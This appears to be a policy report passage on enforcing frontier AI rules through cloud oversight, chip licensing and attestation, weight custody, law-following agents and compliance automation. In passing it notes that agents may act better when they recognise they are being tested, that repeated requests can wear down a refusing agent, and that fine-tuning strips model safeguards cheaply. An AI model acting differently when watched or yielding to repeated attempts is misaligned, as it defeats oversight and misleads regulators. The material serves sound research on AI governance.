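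### The privacy objection

Cloud companies hold confidential material from hospitals, banks, governments and competing AI developers. Once these companies must watch for dangerous AI work, officials may find other uses for the surveillance. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

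In response to privacy concerns, proponents of oversight through cloud companies argue that frontier oversight needs to cover only the few companies that rent enormous numbers of chips, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, not companies. The cloud company would mostly use billing and performance data it already collects. It could keep those records to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

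Microsoft has shown that a cloud company can act on its business records alone. In September 2025, it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

These replies are convincing for large training runs, but weaker for rules about how people use a model, because checking those could mean reading users' conversations. Confidential computing might help. It hides code and data from the cloud company, while the chip produces a signed statement about one agreed fact, such as whether a particular test took place. But the cloud company then can't check anything the customer hasn't agreed to prove.

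The scope of the rules may also grow. Rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing power the customer used. Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier developers, partly to avoid that burden. The November rule has a minimum of about 750 chips, but that is far below the frontier. Congress could set a higher threshold for domestic monitoring in the statute, require regular reviews as technology improves, and bar agencies from using the records for unrelated investigations.

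## Controls built into AI chips

A developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to cut it off, but it still needs chips, which another company usually makes. If those chips needed regular permission from a regulator to keep working, the developer could not train a model without that permission, even in its own data centres.

Engineers have worked out fairly detailed designs for such a lock, but nobody has shown one that a determined owner couldn't bypass. The chip controls that Nvidia and Congress are adopting only report where exported chips are, so that officials can catch smuggling to China. They don't limit what an American developer does with chips in the United States.

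### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows unless it holds a current licence. It doesn't need a constant network connection, because the licence is a small file that the owner loads at intervals. The licensing authority signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create new licences. The process has six steps:

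1. The chip maker stores the authority's public key in the chip.
2. When a licence is due, the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the authority with the chip's identity.
3. The authority decides whether the owner qualifies. If so, it signs a licence for that chip and that number, with a limit in days or operations.
4. The owner loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature and the number.
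5. The chip counts down towards the limit as it works.
6. When the limit runs out, the chip stops or slows until it receives a new licence.

The licensing authority could be a government agency, or the chip maker acting on an agency's instructions. The random number prevents the owner from copying one licence onto thousands of chips or reusing it every week.

Designs differ in what happens when a chip's license expires, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In a scheme from the research institute RAND, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The researcher James Petrie would spread thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each disabling a piece of essential logic when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of Nvidia's H100.

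A simpler version needs only three security features and no new hardware. The chip must run only firmware (its built-in software) that carries the maker's signature, or the owner could delete the licence check. It must block any return to older firmware that lacks the check. It also needs protected memory that keeps a record of used licences even when the power is lost. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. If so, Nvidia could add basic licensing to existing chips with a firmware update, possibly within a year. The owner would have to install the update, so a regulator would need to confirm that it had been installed.

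### A seven-day licence

The length of a licence limits how far an unapproved training run can get:

largest unapproved run = number of chips × effective speed × licence length

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law, in about 29 days. If the chips' licences last seven days and the authority refuses to renew them, the run stops at about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

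Seven days would be too long for a larger developer, since about 413,000 of these chips could finish the run in a week. It would also be too long for a lower threshold such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 operations, which the 100,000 chips would pass in less than three days.

Falling back to 1% performance would be enough to stop the training, because the rest of the run would take six years. But 100,000 chips at 1% can still do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. A developer could probably use them to run a finished model for its own researchers, though the answers would be slow. If the rule also forbids internal use, the chips have to stop completely.

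Short licences are riskier for honest developers, because a failure at the licensing office could shut down their chips. In December 2018, an expired software certificate in Ericsson equipment cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day. A regulator could reduce this danger by letting owners renew a seven-day licence every day, so that every chip always has at least six days left. But a developer that had broken the rules could then keep running its chips for up to a week after the regulator refused to renew. Offline licensing therefore can't replace a shutdown order when a model has to stop within hours.

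A basic licence also does not limit the kind of work a chip may do. If a hospital's software and forbidden training ran on the same chips, refusing to renew the licence would stop both. A cloud company faces the same problem when it suspends an account. A regulator could renew the licences in one data centre and not in another, but it would then need proof that the licensed chips were not doing the forbidden work.

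### What a chip can prove

Remote attestation supplies some of this proof. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware. It can then use the key to sign a report of what it is running, and a regulator can verify the report remotely. The H100 already has this feature because cloud customers want assurance that other users of the same machines can't read their data.

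With more development, attestation could also let outside evaluators check whether staff were using the version of a model that the evaluators had tested. Each chip would sign a digital fingerprint of the weights it was running, and a regulator could compare that fingerprint with the tested version's. But attestation provides information only about the chips that respond. Ansari also notes that the protected mode in Nvidia's H100 generation doesn't yet cover many chips working together, and frontier training uses thousands.

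Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers such counters the cheapest option and the weakest against a hostile owner, and suggests using them for domestic rules while providers cooperate. A meter shows how much work a chip did but not its purpose, so the regulator still has to connect the readings to a particular model.

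Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the round trip was at most 600 kilometres and the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion can delay the reply even when the chip is where it should be.

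Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions. A second chip, called the guarantee processor, would share a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip and inspect the instructions and data entering and leaving it. The guarantee processor could keep a signed record of how much computing a run used and which data went into it, and could block operations that its rules forbid. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secrets and might permanently disable itself. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Nobody has published how much inspecting all the traffic would slow the AI chip down.

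| Mechanism | What it can show | What it can prevent | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Nothing on its own | Needs engineering but no basic research, if done in software |
| Remote attestation | Which firmware and software a chip is running | Nothing on its own | The same for commercial versions; needs research to withstand a hostile owner |
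| Compute metering | How many operations a chip has done | Nothing, unless a licence sets a limit | Needs research |
| Offline licensing | Which chips have received permission | Most or all work after the licence expires | Needs research, if built into hardware |
| FlexHEG | How much computing and which data a run used | Any operation that the rules forbid | Needs research |

### How ready these controls are

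Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms, from those that regulators could use now to those that exist only as ideas. The first group includes cloud billing records, power meters, physical inspections and export controls, but no controls built into the chip itself. Requiring several parties to approve a training run is in the last group because nobody has built a prototype.

The ratings look better for controls on models that are already running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates another 20 mechanisms for monitoring a model's use, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits on it. Fifteen of them use technology that a major provider already uses commercially. Controls on running models are becoming more important as models do more computation for each answer. In one of the paper's examples, a capability needs 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another,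 which makes up the difference with extra computation when it runs. A meter that counted only training operations would miss the second model.

But the existence of the technology doesn't show that it would work against an unwilling company. Ansari's encouraging result assumes that whoever runs the model cooperates, and that the users who attack it have low or medium capability. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A frontier developer has many of the same skills as such a state, and it often runs its own models. It could, for example, misreport which model is in use or retrain a model to remove the restrictions inside it. Ansari finds that controls outside the model can survive such retraining, so a regulator should prefer those.

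The ratings are one researcher's judgment. For the second taxonomy, another rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

### When a lock adds something to a report

A chip that blocks forbidden work has less of an advantage over one that only reports it if the owner also has a large stockpile of chips without such controls, because the owner can do the work on those instead. In *Part III* of their FlexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish using such a stockpile from tampering with covered chips.

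If chips already report what they do, adding a lock that blocks forbidden training changes very little. An owner that wants to train a forbidden model in secret will avoid the covered chips with or without the lock, and the regulator will have to find the run on uncovered chips by other means, such as a power meter, an informant or a register of old chips. If the owner uses covered chips anyway, their reports reveal the breach, and the authorities can respond without a lock.

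Aarne and Petrie focus mainly on agreements between states. They point out that stockpiles matter for upholding a norm worldwide, but not for preventing specific actors from doing dangerous work on specific chips. A domestic regulator's aim is often close to the second, since it knows the few companies at the frontier and roughly where their data centres are.

A developer might have the 100,000 chips from the earlier example, all covered, and 10,000 older chips that aren't. If the lock forces it onto the older chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes 289 days instead of 29. The run is still possible, but the regulator gains more than eight months to find it and go to court.

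Domestically, the argument against locks is strongest when a rule concerns the use of a finished model. Ten thousand old chips are more than enough to run one, so the developer would lose little by moving. The argument is also strong when a developer can rent enough chips abroad or spread its training over many small sites.

A meter fails completely when a developer openly refuses to obey, because the regulator learns nothing new from its reports. A lock that requires a new licence within a week would stop the covered chips without the developer's help. This is the main reason to want a lock as well as a meter for enforcing a shutdown order.

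### Tracking exported chips

The chip controls closest to widespread use target smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they detect.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check: in-person inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and methods that locate the chip electronically. They looked for checks that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and one electronic method, the timed exchange with a trusted server, met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted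 chips per dollar than the timed exchange.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends the timed exchange, with inspectors following up suspicious results. An independent body certified by the Commerce Department would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The researchers expect this to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also warn that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Even a perfect system would show that a developer's chips were in its own data centre, but not what they were being used for.

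On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The requirement covers only some foreign customers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. As described, the software tracks chips but doesn't disable them.

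The newly announced requirement is hard to reconcile with the industry's earlier position. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

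### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act began as a separate bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Eastland, citing unnamed people, reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. When she wrote, Congress had not published the final text or held the final votes.

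The requirements have become less strict. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in chips. In June, the bill's sponsor proposed a version for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), that allowed a year. It also let the department accept periodic audits or a trusted company's assurance that all its chips were accounted for, instead of electronic checks. The department could waive the requirements if they placed too great a burden on American competitiveness. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources say the bill changed little in the last negotiations.

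*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post about the bill's March version, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but both points follow fairly directly from the bill's wording. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could make the chips easier to attack.

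The Chip Security Act is of little use for enforcing domestic frontier AI rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the Act's purpose as preventing the smuggling of advanced chips to foreign adversaries. Huizenga's June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, demand physical changes to hardware for location checks, or apply the section to chips in the United States. Congress would have to pass another law to make an American developer's chips depend on a licence.

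It could still help indirectly. If Nvidia builds secure reporting into the chips it exports, adding the same feature to chips it sells in the United States should cost less. Officials and companies would also learn how often the checks fail and how owners try to defeat them, which would be useful to know before anyone builds chips that can switch themselves off.

### Chips already in use

A new hardware design does not affect the chips that developers already own. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop metering and similar controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to matter. If work started at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

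Old chips become less useful for frontier training as the compute it requires grows, but they will be able to run trained models for much longer, and better algorithms will let them train models they can't train now. A regulator could require developers to register their old chips and prove that they had destroyed or sold them. A firmware update would add controls to many of these chips sooner, but those controls would be less secure.

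The rule would also have to bind every company that designs AI chips. Google helps to design the chips it uses for its own models, so it would be helping to build the controls meant to restrain it. For a similar problem between rival groups of countries, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each group build the protective case for the other's chips. A domestic regulator could likewise have an independent company design and test the guarantee processor for Google.

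### Tampering

Nvidia has already tried and failed to restrict what customers do with its chips. In February 2021 it released a graphics card that roughly halved its own speed when it detected software mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners could buy or download tools that defeated it on most of the affected cards. A frontier developer would have far better engineers than most miners and much more to gain from defeating such a limit.

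Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Ordinary companies would mostly look for flaws in the software, which signed firmware and careful design can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups might also attack the hardware, and states could take chips apart in specialised laboratories. A frontier developer has a company's motives and could probably afford some of a state's methods. Existing commercial features are a weak defence against such a developer because they weren't designed to protect a chip from someone who physically possesses it.

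However, physical attacks are hard to repeat on a large scale. Someone who defeats the lock on one chip in a laboratory must still defeat thousands more before a training run is possible. Ansari therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, rather than chips that nobody can open. A domestic regulator could make good use of such evidence because it can send inspectors to the data centre. If a developer has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 100 at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered 10,000, the chance is well over 99%.

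This reasoning applies to large-scale training. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few altered chips may be enough for smaller violations, and that one may be enough to extract a model's weights.

Attackers could also corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect every chip at once. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. That would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only if the testers could recognise the flaw. They therefore recommend open designs with a written reason for each choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

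### Who holds the keys

Whoever holds the private key can shut down every chip that depends on it, without asking a court or sending anyone an order. In June, Anthropic could have refused the Commerce Department's directive and fought the case with its models still running. If its chips had needed licences, the government could have let the licences lapse instead. An official could cause the same shutdown out of malice or by mistake, and so could a hacker who disabled the licensing system. A thief who copied the key could issue licences to anyone.

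Foreign buyers have even more reason to object, because the key would probably be in the United States. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against kill switches. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative because of such political objections. If a regulator wants licensing only at home, exported chips should probably have no licence check.

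The usual reply is to divide the key among several holders, so that no single one can act alone. The number of signatures a renewal requires makes a great difference. With five holders, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Holders who must refuse to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures lets any one holder shut down the industry. It also makes renewals less reliable. If each holder independently fails to respond to 2% of renewals, about 10% of renewals fail when all five must sign, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 when three are enough. For a domestic system, requiring three of five is much better. The holders might include the regulator, an officer of the courts and a technical agency, provided that the same minister can't dismiss them all.

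Ansari lists several unsolved problems with shared control, including how to manage the keys, who chooses the holders and what happens when a holder doesn't respond. The law would also need an exception to the Administrative Procedure Act's rule on timely renewals. Without one, the holders might have to keep signing for a developer under investigation. If Congress grants the exception, it should also require written reasons for any refusal to sign and a quick appeal, since a developer whose chips have stopped can't wait a year for a judgment.

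Dividing the licensing key would still leave one company with too much power. The chip accepts any firmware its maker has signed, so Nvidia could sign a version that ignored licences, or one that stopped every chip. It could also do this by mistake, as the accidental release in 2021 shows. New firmware for licensed chips should therefore also need signatures from people outside the company who have read the code.

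## Custody of model weights, and models that refuse unlawful tasks

Chip controls limit what a developer can compute, but they don't take away the models it already has. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under half an hour, leaving no trace in the original.

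### Why nobody can undo publication

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and copies kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests.

A published model also becomes cheaper to run over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, a model that needs $100,000 worth of chips today will need about $34,000 worth in three years. The paper also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

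Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and the lag determines how long an order against a closed model can keep a capability out of circulation. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025. It used different measures for the two estimates, so the lag may not have shrunk that fast, and even the later estimate is now more than a year old. If three months is still roughly right, withdrawing a closed model gives defenders about that long before anyone can download something similar.

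### Orders to preserve, surrender or delete weights

Preservation is the easiest of these orders to check. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single number, and gives it to the regulator. An inspector can later compute the fingerprint again to see whether it matches. This check would suit the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights after a shutdown. The regulator should collect the fingerprint while the model is still in service, because otherwise the developer could preserve a different version.

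Requiring developers to surrender a model's weights, as in the proposal to give them to the National Security Agency before release, lets officials test the model without relying on the developer's staff. Officials can confirm that they have the right model by comparing its answers with those of the publicly available version, but they can't do this for a model that the developer uses only internally. The developer also keeps its own copy, so surrendering the weights doesn't stop it from using the model.

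Deletion would stop the developer, but it is almost impossible to prove. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models, and in 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to do the same. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, which is reasonable proof from a small company with little to gain by lying. A frontier developer has far more to gain, and searching its storage cannot rule out a copy kept elsewhere. It could also train a similar model again, so the order might only delay it by a few months and make it pay for another training run, though that delay could still be valuable.

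Encryption could make deletion more credible. If the weights have only ever existed in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy useless. This works only if the developer hasn't kept a copy of the key, so it has to give up sole control of the key before any dispute begins.

### Encrypted weights and divided keys

A developer could run a model without ever holding its weights in readable form:

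1. The developer stores only encrypted weights.
2. An approved chip proves to the key holders which firmware and software it is running.
3. The key holders send the key to a protected area inside the chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model.
5. When the chip restarts, it loses the key and has to ask again.

Parts of this already exist as confidential computing. Gomes reports that most versions still run on ordinary processors, and that AI chips were on average 12 times as fast in tests with DeepSeek models. One research system moves a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but only if the program's stored state is no larger than 16 kilobytes. A two-terabyte model is more than 100 million times larger. Some hybrid designs keep a small secret part of the model in the protected area and run the heavy computation outside it. This may be enough to protect a small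 model from its users.

Protecting weights from the company that made them is much harder. A developer that trains a model in the ordinary way has a readable copy before anyone encrypts it, so training would also have to happen on protected hardware. This would hamper safety researchers, who often need to read and alter the weights to understand how a model works. They could work within the protected hardware, but every tool they used would need approval.

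Dividing the key prevents any single party from running the model. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 with each step to the right. Three holders receive the heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

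ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, divides control of that system's master key. Its staff can use the key only when at least three of seven outside volunteers take part. The simplest arrangement for model weights would split the key between the developer and an outside custodian, with both shares needed to run the model. The custodian could stop the model by withholding its share, but couldn't run it alone. The shares would have to be combined only inside the chip, since a developer that saw the whole key once could keep it.

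Custody of model weights has an advantage over licensing chips, because a custodian can withhold the key to one model without affecting a hospital's software running on the same chips.

The parties also have to trust the hardware. For rival groups of countries, Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing two security processors with the same specification, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think it would be tolerable if pairing raised the cost of the security measures from, for example, 5% to 10%. A developer and a regulator could similarly each choose the supplier of one processor.

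Depositing the weights with a third party is simpler. Software companies already leave source code with escrow agents, who release it to customers if the company fails. Doing the same with weights would help preserve and test models, but the developer could still run its own copy.

| Arrangement | What exists | What is still a proposal | Can the developer run the model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on approved hardware | Confidential computing, mostly for smaller models | Training and running a frontier model entirely inside it | Yes, if it controls the key or has a readable copy |
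| Divided keys | Shared control of other important keys | Dividing the key to a frontier model | No, unless it has a readable copy |
| Deposit with a third party | Commercial escrow of source code | Compulsory deposit of frontier weights | Yes |

### Theft, and governments with keys

Every complete copy gives thieves another target. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 10% with one copy and 26% with three. Dividing the keys reduces the risk. If a thief needs shares from two custodians, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing its share, the chance that both lose their shares in the same year is about 1 in 2,500. The real risk would be higher if both custodians used the same flawed software or if someone could steal a readable copy from the developer.

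Governments aren't especially safe custodians. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used one of these tools and disrupted hospitals across England.

A government with the whole key and a copy of the weights could also run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access while keeping the encryption, and the scheme soon failed.

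A government should hold enough of the key to block a model but not enough to run it. The government could still abuse its power to block. Gomes proposes recording every use of such powers in a tamper-evident log, letting civil society groups inspect the log and challenge decisions, and making the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them.

### The case for moving governance to hardware

Custody arrangements can't help once a readable copy of the weights is public. Gomes argues that governments should therefore rely less on restricting downloads and more on controlling the hardware that runs models.

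Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, so for much of the world open-weight models are the most practical way to build independent AI capacity. Gomes expects people who lose access to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers, where regulators see less. Closed models can also be tampered with. Researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20.

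Gomes proposes three rules to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware.
- Chips report at regular intervals and lose some of their capability if they miss a report.

Gomes is right that restricting downloads has limits, but these rules miss much of the danger the paper describes. Retraining a model on ten examples takes far too little computation to appear in the records of large runs. Gomes criticises the EU's rules for the same gap. The second rule can't control weights that people have already downloaded in readable form. A new model that ran only on approved hardware would not be open-weight by Gomes's own definition, which includes being able to run and adapt the model without depending on a central provider. Gomes also points out that people can run smaller models on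 consumer computers, which controls on data-centre chips wouldn't cover.

The evidence that restriction drives activity underground is weak too. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but the smugglers were evading hardware controls, the kind Gomes recommends. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Most of those staff presumably wanted a convenient chatbot, and the survey doesn't show that limits on open weights led them to use those tools.

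Gomes accepts that old chips will remain outside the system for years, and compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. But every reduction in lead did some good, whereas a small stock of uncontrolled chips may be enough to run the most dangerous model. Hardware controls are better suited to large training runs and large commercial services. For the most dangerous models, a government still has to decide before release whether the developer may publish the weights, because nobody can repair downloaded copies in the way that OpenAI can close or repair its customisation service.

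### Agents that refuse unlawful work

To carry out a large violation, a developer's leaders need other people to train the model, move the weights and alter the logs, and any of them might refuse or inform a regulator. AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, could remove this obstacle. In the earlier whistleblowing example, 50 people knew about a breach, and the chance that at least one would report it was about 40%. If agents did most of the work and only 10 people knew, the chance would fall to about 10%.

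In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Their main concern is that a government could replace officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with software that would obey them. The idea also applies to frontier developers. If a company's agents refused to restart a suspended model or falsify a safety record, its leaders would need more human accomplices to do either.

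A law could require agents to reach a minimum test score before developers deploy them. It could also hold companies liable for using lawless agents, or require chips that run only certified agents. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about compulsory testing for agents in government, but are unsure which advance requirements private companies should face.

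The developer's control of training is the biggest weakness. A company that trains a law-following agent for its customers can train another for itself without that restriction, and many developers already keep internal models with fewer safeguards. Certified chips would help only if the developer couldn't bypass them. An honest developer may also fail, because current training methods don't reliably make agents follow any set of rules, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Leaders could also split a violation into harmless-looking tasks, asking one agent to back up a file and another to reserve some chips.

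Disputes over the law would be almost as troublesome. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule if no one bribed the judge or hid the evidence. But many legal questions never reach a court, and others arise before a court has ruled on them. In June, an agent at Anthropic might have had to decide whether letting a Canadian use Fable 5 was an illegal export, a question legal scholars were still debating. If agents obey every official order until a court overturns it, one letter with a doubtful legal basis could halt work across the industry. If they follow their own interpretation of the law instead, the developer can influence it through training.

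O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report further doubts in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. If agents always obeyed the law, rules that officials rarely enforce could have harsh effects, and designers would have to choose whether agents follow a law's literal words or its purpose. A short list of clear prohibitions would avoid much of this. Agents could refuse to restart a model under a shutdown order, to alter safety logs or to move weights out of approved storage. Lawyers could handle the harder questions.

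The original proposal would also place legal duties on the AI agents themselves without making them full legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. Some workshop participants feared that it would distract from the developers' responsibility. Such duties seem unnecessary for enforcing frontier rules, because a regulator can place the duty on the developer, which has money to lose and whose executives can be prosecuted.

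Finally, a regulator has to check that the agents refuse unlawful tasks. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, but an agent that knows the law may still break it. Tests may not reveal this, because the agent may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

High scores can also mislead because a user can repeat a refused request. If an agent refuses an unlawful request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 230 times has about a 90% chance of getting it to comply at least once. A human employee, by contrast, would remember the first request. Companies should therefore have to keep a record of refusals that their leaders can't erase, and let inspectors send the agents unlawful requests without warning.

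### Making compliance cheaper

AI could also reduce the temptation to break a rule by doing the work the rule requires. In the Institute for Law & AI paper *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to test models, watch for incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions at much lower cost. This lowers G in the compliance condition whenever a company breaks a rule to save money. Suppose a reporting duty costs $20 million a year and a company that ignores it has a 20% chance of paying a fine. Leaving other losses aside, the fine must be at least $100 million to deter the company. If automation cuts the cost of the duty to $2 million, a $10 million fine is enough.

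Automation helps much less when the company gains by moving faster. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a mandatory six-month wait before publishing weights, which takes six months even if all the paperwork is automated. Some tests also can't be fully automated because they need people.

One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a rule until software can do most of the compliance work. The proposal's sample bill would fine anyone who, without authorisation, exported the weights of certain models that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool would have to cost at most $10,000 per test, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

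Even a tool that accurate would flag more safe models than dangerous ones if dangerous models were rare. Among 1,000 models, five of them dangerous, it would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about ten. People would have to examine the 15 or so flagged models, which is manageable but adds to the cost.

The larger risk, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous models arrive before the tool does. They argue that triggers would encourage companies to build compliance tools by promising them a market, which is plausible for independent software companies. But a frontier developer may have the best models and data for building the tool, and one that dislikes the rule could postpone it by withholding its help. A fixed start date, moved earlier if the tool is ready, would remove the incentive to withhold help.

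O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies using an approved tool properly could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. They would deny this protection to a company that gave the tool misleading information or manipulated it. But the regulator would first have to discover the manipulation, and a frontier developer is unusually good at getting AI systems to produce the answers it wants. It could alter a model repeatedly until the tool passed it, without making the model any safer. A regulator could make this harder by running the final test itself with a version of the tool the developer hadn't seen, and by still inspecting some of the companies that passed.

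## Whether governments will enforce, and enforce fairly

A developer that knows it will be caught may still break a rule if it expects the government to forgive the breach. The chance of a sanction, p, depends partly on officials, who may have good reasons to do nothing. Officials may also punish a company that has broken no safety rule. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models.

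### Threats that cost too much to carry out

Suppose hospitals, banks and the armed forces all rely on one developer's model. The law requires an outside test of each new version, and the penalty for skipping it is suspension of the model. The developer moves first, and the government responds:

- The developer obeys. Neither it nor the country gains or loses anything.
- The developer skips the test. The government then has two choices:
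  - It suspends the model. The developer loses $10 billion and the country loses $20 billion.
  - It forgives the breach. The developer gains $2 billion, and the country bears a risk worth $5 billion.

Once the developer has skipped the test, the government loses less by forgiving it than by punishing it. The developer can work this out beforehand, so the threat of a $10 billion loss doesn't stop it from skipping the test. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government would gain by binding itself in advance to punish, but when the time comes it prefers not to.

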